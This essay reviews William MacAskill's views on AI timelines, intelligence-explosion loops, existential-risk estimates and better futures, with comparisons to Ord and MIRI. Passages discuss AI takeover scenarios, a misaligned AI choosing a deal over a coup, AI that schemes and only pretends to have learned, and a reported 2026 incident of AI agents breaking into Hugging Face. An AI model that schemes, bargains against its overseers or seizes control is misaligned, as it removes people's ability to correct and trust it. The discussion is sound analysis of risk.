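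Past estimates for several kinds of software suggest that doubling the effort has usually more than doubled performance. But AI researchers would also need computing power for their experiments, and better algorithms do not provide more chips. Davidson, whose modelling MacAskill considers the most thorough, gives the software loop only a 50% chance of taking off. Even if it does, he expects algorithms to become perhaps a thousand times more efficient, though the theoretical maximum is up to a billion times. MacAskill compared a thousandfold gain to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

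In the second loop, AI designs chips that deliver more computation per dollar, and the extra computation runs more and better AI. This loop is slower because it requires manufacturing the chips.

In the third loop, which is industrial, robots and AI build factories that make more robots, chips and factories. MacAskill thinks most people neglect this loop, although he considers it the most certain of the three. Two automated factories can make twice as much as one, and if their products also make the next factories slightly more efficient, growth accelerates. To illustrate how fast this could happen, he borrows an example from Carl Shulman. Fruit flies, which are tiny machines that move, feed themselves and have brains, can double their total mass within a week in ideal conditions.

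The industrial loop is much further from being underway. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of "an extremely drunk person". The industrial and chip loops therefore mostly concern what happens after human-level AI. The software loop could also make human-level AI arrive sooner, since AI can speed up research before it can do all the work itself.

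### How well does the argument stand up?

MacAskill volunteered that superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, do not share his views. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* called their forecasts weak evidence, because they had badly misjudged the growth of computing power and had earned their reputations on near-term politics. Superforecasters have since moved towards his view, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which covers repeated surveys of the same people by a forecasting panel called LEAP. Between the first survey and the eighth, their most common expectation shifted from AI being the technology of the decade to it being the technology of the century. But the median expert on the panel still expected AGI only by 2050, so MacAskill's forecast of three to five years remains well outside the consensus.

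A more serious problem is that research needs more than thought. Drug trials take time however clever the researchers are. MacAskill joked that we still might not know what a good diet is, because an ideal trial would last 70 years. But he also argued that human minds still do most research, citing an estimate that labour accounts for about 80 percent of it and capital for 20. He and Moorhouse added that AI could reuse old data, run simulations and design far better experiments. They also argued that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine.

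That last reply depends on how much those fields matter, because a century's worth of progress in mathematics would not necessarily bring a century's worth of new technology. In the interview, MacAskill said that knowing all of mathematics might change the world less than the atomic bomb did.

In a footnote to the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse discussed a model suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which AI does the easily divided research first and then increasingly has to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A 10 million-fold increase in effort would make technology grow at just under 20 percent a year, not far above the 15 percent needed for a tenfold speed-up. They conceded that this was close enough that "the case no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. They still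 thought a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. Their conclusion is plausible, but it relies on judgement about experiments much more than a reader would expect from the enormous numbers in the table.

Society could also refuse, which MacAskill considered the most plausible way for things to happen later than he expected. Nobody clones people, even though no world government banned it. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of twins to resist HIV, the global outcry helped send him to prison. During COVID, no country let people buy vaccines on the open market. People also tend to grow more cautious as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less to gain. But he thought the pressure to go ahead would keep growing while society refused, until many countries could build factories that copied themselves every month.

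Davidson's even odds concern the software loop, which the conservative scenario already leaves out, so they don't weaken that scenario. But they mean the most sudden version of an intelligence explosion is about as likely as not.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In 2026 Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them are very unsure themselves. He used Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, as an example. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2030, but his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

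Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of science. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that it was unlikely to arrive within nine months, but that he could not rule it out.

Ord's view is more compatible with MacAskill's than it sounds. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance within five years, which is enough to take seriously. A median of 2038 also fits with MacAskill's view that AI will probably match human research effort within two decades. Ord is mainly warning people who hear "three to five years" against planning for nothing else.

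MacAskill and Ord differ more about what happens next. Ord thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. He also expects that even a superintelligent system would take time to transform the economy. He compares it to a brilliant graduate who still lacks the experience to run Apple, and estimates that reaching senior-level performance could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If the same is true of scientific research, AI would take longer to match human researchers, but the growth MacAskill expects after that point would not be much slower.

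In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said he expected AI to become a larger and larger part of the economy "until essentially the whole economy is automated", but he didn't say by what year. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists several articles from the following months about how to prepare for powerful AI or what character to give it, and another, *The Saturation View*, about population ethics.

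### The evidence from 2026

The period MacAskill named ends sometime between March 2028 and March 2030, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. One early check is how forecasters who track AI closely revised their estimates during 2026.

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, reported that his median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's model also uses measurements from METR, the organisation behind the seven-month doubling that MacAskill and Moorhouse cited, so the forecast is not independent support for MacAskill's extrapolation. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) compared events with its scenario *AI 2027*, one of the fastest published forecasts, and found that progress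 was about 70 to 90 percent as fast as predicted.

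## How likely does he now think catastrophe is, and what does he count as one?

MacAskill came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming much more pessimistic about it. Posting on the forum LessWrong as wdmacaskill, he put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent, a range that includes the 3 percent he gave in 2022 for misaligned takeover. He added that the number "depends on what exactly you mean". His other recent estimates run from under 1 percent to over 50 percent because they concern different events.

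| Event | Period | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI | Not stated | 1–10% |
| Extinction, or lock-in to a future of almost no value | This century | A little under 20% |
| An event that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars | By 2100 | Under 1% |
| An event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation | By 2100 | Over 50% |
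| The human species survives, if AI disempowers humanity | Until after 2100 | Over 50%, perhaps 80% or more |

The figure of almost 20 percent comes from a comment on *Better Futures*, a series of essays MacAskill published in 2025. One essay used a 20 percent risk as an example, and he said his own estimate was slightly lower, though not ten times lower. His estimate covers lock-in to nearly worthless futures as well as extinction.

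The last three figures come from comments he posted in May 2026. He was replying to *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* by the longtermist Michelle Hutchinson (2026), which asked why people who used to worry about extinction now worried more about dangers such as extreme concentration of power. MacAskill repeated his 2022 argument that an AI takeover would not end civilisation. He said the AI systems would almost certainly still settle other star systems. He added that if a pandemic killed every human, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable. One reader asked whether he had allowed for mirror life, meaning synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The question is fair because such organisms might devastate plants and animals too, leaving far fewer species from which a technological one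 could evolve.

The figure of over 50 percent is for an event that affects the long-term value of civilisation, for better or worse, so it is not the probability of a disaster. MacAskill conceded that an event with predictable effects is less likely, but he still thought it far more likely than one that prevents life from reaching other stars.

### Would a takeover kill everyone?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, expects a much worse outcome. Rob Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. They think superintelligent AI would very likely pursue its own goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. If researchers build it with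 anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The usual explanation is that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else.

MacAskill answered that "we're really not many atoms at all". He estimated that present civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and that the human species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. So it would be enough for a few AI systems to care very slightly about keeping some people around. They might do so out of concern or nostalgia, to honour promises made to win human support, or because they wanted to study us. They might also worry that they were in a simulation run by humans.

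This argument is strongest for AI systems that already have secure control. While people can still switch them off or build a rival, leaving people alive puts the systems at risk as well as using resources. AI systems would also probably use Earth first, and very rapid industrial growth could make it uninhabitable unless some of them acted to prevent that. Sparing humanity would then require slower growth, which could mean giving up far more resources than it would take to feed people.

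MacAskill's 80 percent also refers to the species surviving, so a takeover could kill most people and still count as survival. Another commenter, Linch, thought a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5 percent of people or more than 95 percent. MacAskill thinks that in most scenarios people would feel "pretty fine" about losing control. That fits his prediction to 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that people would hand more and more decisions to AI advisers as they came to trust them over several years.

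If we treat his 1 to 10 percent as the chance of a takeover and give humanity an 80 percent chance of surviving one, the chance of human extinction through takeover is 0.2 to 2 percent. But the distinction between takeover and extinction explains little of his disagreement with MIRI, which is mostly about whether AI will take control at all. As *Levels of Doom* points out, many of Yudkowsky's arguments still apply if some AI systems care enough about humanity to preserve it. Those arguments would then imply near-certain disempowerment instead of extinction.

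### Why he is more optimistic about alignment

MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and found its arguments worse than he had expected. Replying to a critic of the review, he agreed that the risk was worryingly high and called the current situation "f-ing crazy". But he couldn't see how anyone could be confident that all alignment work would fall short without a worldwide ban on AI development. AI systems of roughly human ability could help with that work, and safeguards could give it more time.

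He suggested that much of the difference in optimism about alignment between him and people such as Carl Shulman might come from their views on how fast an intelligence explosion would be. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to much larger jumps, and says he could easily change his mind. A smaller jump leaves more room for trial and error, since researchers can study each generation of AI before they have to align the next.

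In the February interview he also proposed making AI systems risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would rather strike a deal than attempt a coup. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, buying it off would take at least $500 trillion. If each extra dollar matters less to it than the last, as with most people, it might settle for a small but certain payment. Companies could then pay AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned.

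But an AI can't sue a company that breaks its word, and it may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. MacAskill suggested setting up a charity whose trustees have a legal duty to honour such deals. He accepted that deals would be pointless with an AI so powerful that it was sure to win. Training an AI to avoid risk may also fail if it is already scheming and only pretends to have learned.

MacAskill wants AI development to slow down when AI begins to automate AI research, which he considers the most dangerous period. He opposes a halt to new training runs now. He argued that a halt would let less careful companies catch up with the leaders while everyone kept stockpiling chips, and that if someone then broke the agreement, progress could be faster than before. He has gone back and forth on whether faster AI development is good or bad at present, and on LessWrong he leaned towards mildly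 good.

### From takeover to the grand challenges

MacAskill worries about much more than misalignment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse treated AI takeover as one of several "grand challenges", developments that could greatly change how well the future goes. If a century of new technology arrives in a decade, governments will have to deal with new weapons, extreme concentrations of power, digital minds and competition for outer space at nearly the same time, and solving alignment would not settle any of these.

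He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition. If governments are going to build superintelligence, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to the United States acting alone, because five countries are unlikely to all become authoritarian. This reasoning holds if the countries' politics are fairly independent, but a coalition offers less protection if one member dominates it or the same pressures affect them all. He has no firm view on whether such a project would be better than leaving development to private companies.

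Some people who worry about existential risk would rather have power in very few hands, because each additional group with dangerous technology could cause a disaster. MacAskill said this was "not an insane view", but he expects any single ruler to have mistaken values, even after reflection. People who win absolute power have often been cruel, and few dare to contradict them once they have it.

MacAskill thinks that making a digital being with preferences is a serious ethical matter even if it isn't conscious. He expects AI rights to be a mainstream concern within about five years.

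He would ban settlement beyond the solar system until 2100. The first groups to reach other stars might gain an advantage that nobody could later undo, and he doesn't think humanity is ready to decide who should have it. Hutchinson doubted that early settlers would keep their lead, because faster probes launched later might overtake them.

He also argued that many of these problems get too little attention. He estimated that effective altruists and AI safety researchers put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of human power. He surveyed 16 people at a February 2026 summit on existential security, and they ranked AI-enabled concentration of power as the top priority, just above misaligned AI. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably skewed.

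Hutchinson saw good reasons for part of this shift, including signs that AI systems understand human wishes better than many people had expected. But she suspected that American politics and the wider appeal of opposing tyrants had also contributed.

### Survival or a better future?

In 2022 MacAskill already saw more to gain from improving civilisation than from prolonging it. In *Better Futures* he put numbers on that comparison by multiplying two quantities:

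expected value = chance of surviving × value of a surviving future

"Surviving" here means avoiding both extinction and lock-in to a nearly worthless future. The best possible future is worth 100 points and extinction is worth nothing. If the chance of surviving is 80 percent and a surviving future is worth 10 points on average, the expected value is 8 points. Ending all existential risk would raise it by 2 points, to 10, while making every surviving future perfect would raise it by 72, to 80.

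Let S be the chance of surviving and F the value of a surviving future as a fraction of the best future. Ending the risk adds (1 − S) × F, which equals F − S × F. Perfecting the future adds S × (1 − F), which equals S − S × F, so it adds more whenever S is larger than F. If F is 10 percent, this holds as long as existential risk is below 90 percent.

| Existential risk | Points gained by ending it | Points gained by perfecting surviving futures |
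|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 72 |
| 50% | 5 | 45 |
| 80% | 8 | 18 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 |

MacAskill acknowledged that his argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. But it is just as sensitive to the value of a surviving future, which is harder to estimate. Someone who thinks that a free, healthy and prosperous civilisation would already be 90 percent as good as the best possible future gets the opposite result. If the risk is 20 percent, ending it would add 18 points and perfecting the future only 8. The calculation also leaves out futures worse than extinction, and preventing those could be worth more than either.

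MacAskill thinks the best uses of the universe's resources are probably far better than the merely good ones, so only a narrow range of futures would be near-best. He therefore rejects the optimistic view, which he calls "easy eutopia". People might converge on the right values if they reflected for long enough, but many will have no interest in reflecting. Others will accept a moral argument but not act on it, as people often do with arguments for vegetarianism.

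MacAskill has more hope for compromise between people who want different things. Someone who cares mostly about Earth could keep the nearby resources, while someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could settle distant galaxies. Both might get more than 99 percent of what they wanted. Trade works less well between two groups that both want the distant galaxies but disagree about which kind of happiness to fill them with. His biggest worry about such a world is extortion, in which people threaten to create something terrible unless others meet their demands.

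He therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state of society that can steer itself towards a near-best future without having settled what that future is. In Wiblin's summary (2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*), the model is the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. When Wiblin asked whether the idea was vacuous, MacAskill admitted that it was "not the most substantive thing", but thought it would stop people from making a permanent mistake in a rush to cure today's ills.

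### Scale and tractability

Nobody can make the future perfect, so the choice of where to work should depend on how much a little more effort would achieve, not on the possible gain of 72 points. On MacAskill's example figures, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.1 points, and raising the value of surviving futures by one percentage point adds 0.8. Work on better futures is therefore the better choice only if raising their value by a percentage point is less than eight times as hard as cutting the risk by one.

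MacAskill concedes that tractability is "still unclear". He argues that neglect makes up for it, since people already want very much to stay alive, but hardly anyone will pay to make sure that distant galaxies are put to good use. In 2020 he argued that even a self-interested United States should pay trillions of dollars for a small cut in the risk of extinction. He doesn't expect it to spend that much, but he expects spending to grow as the dangers become clearer. He also cites the early work on AI takeover, which he had wrongly dismissed.

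Those are good reasons to explore the area, but one example of a neglected field becoming tractable is weak evidence of how often that happens. Andreas Mogensen raised the deeper problem that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of changing a society's values tend to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. He argued that AI could enforce institutions indefinitely, and that settlers might be able to defend a star system against any attacker. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely.

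Preventing extinction has a similar problem. If the risk stays high, preventing extinction this decade may only delay it. Ben Millwood, commenting on Hutchinson's post, noted that people usually expect space settlement to solve this, because no single disaster could reach every colony. But if scattered colonies can protect the species permanently, they might also preserve its institutions and ideas.

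### After the incidents of summer 2026

MacAskill gave all these estimates before July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes the break-in and similar incidents as evidence for arguments that were once theoretical. 80,000 Hours thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

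His own public work that autumn was mostly about money. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), released on 17 October, he and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed the challenges beyond AI takeover and whether donors should pay for AI labour during an intelligence explosion. On 29 November *The Sunday Times* published an interview with him that mentioned the "huge unlock of charitable money" he expected after the AI company Anthropic went public. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, the blogger nescio13 (2026) complained that the interviewer never asked how far effective altruism was responsible for the danger of extinction.
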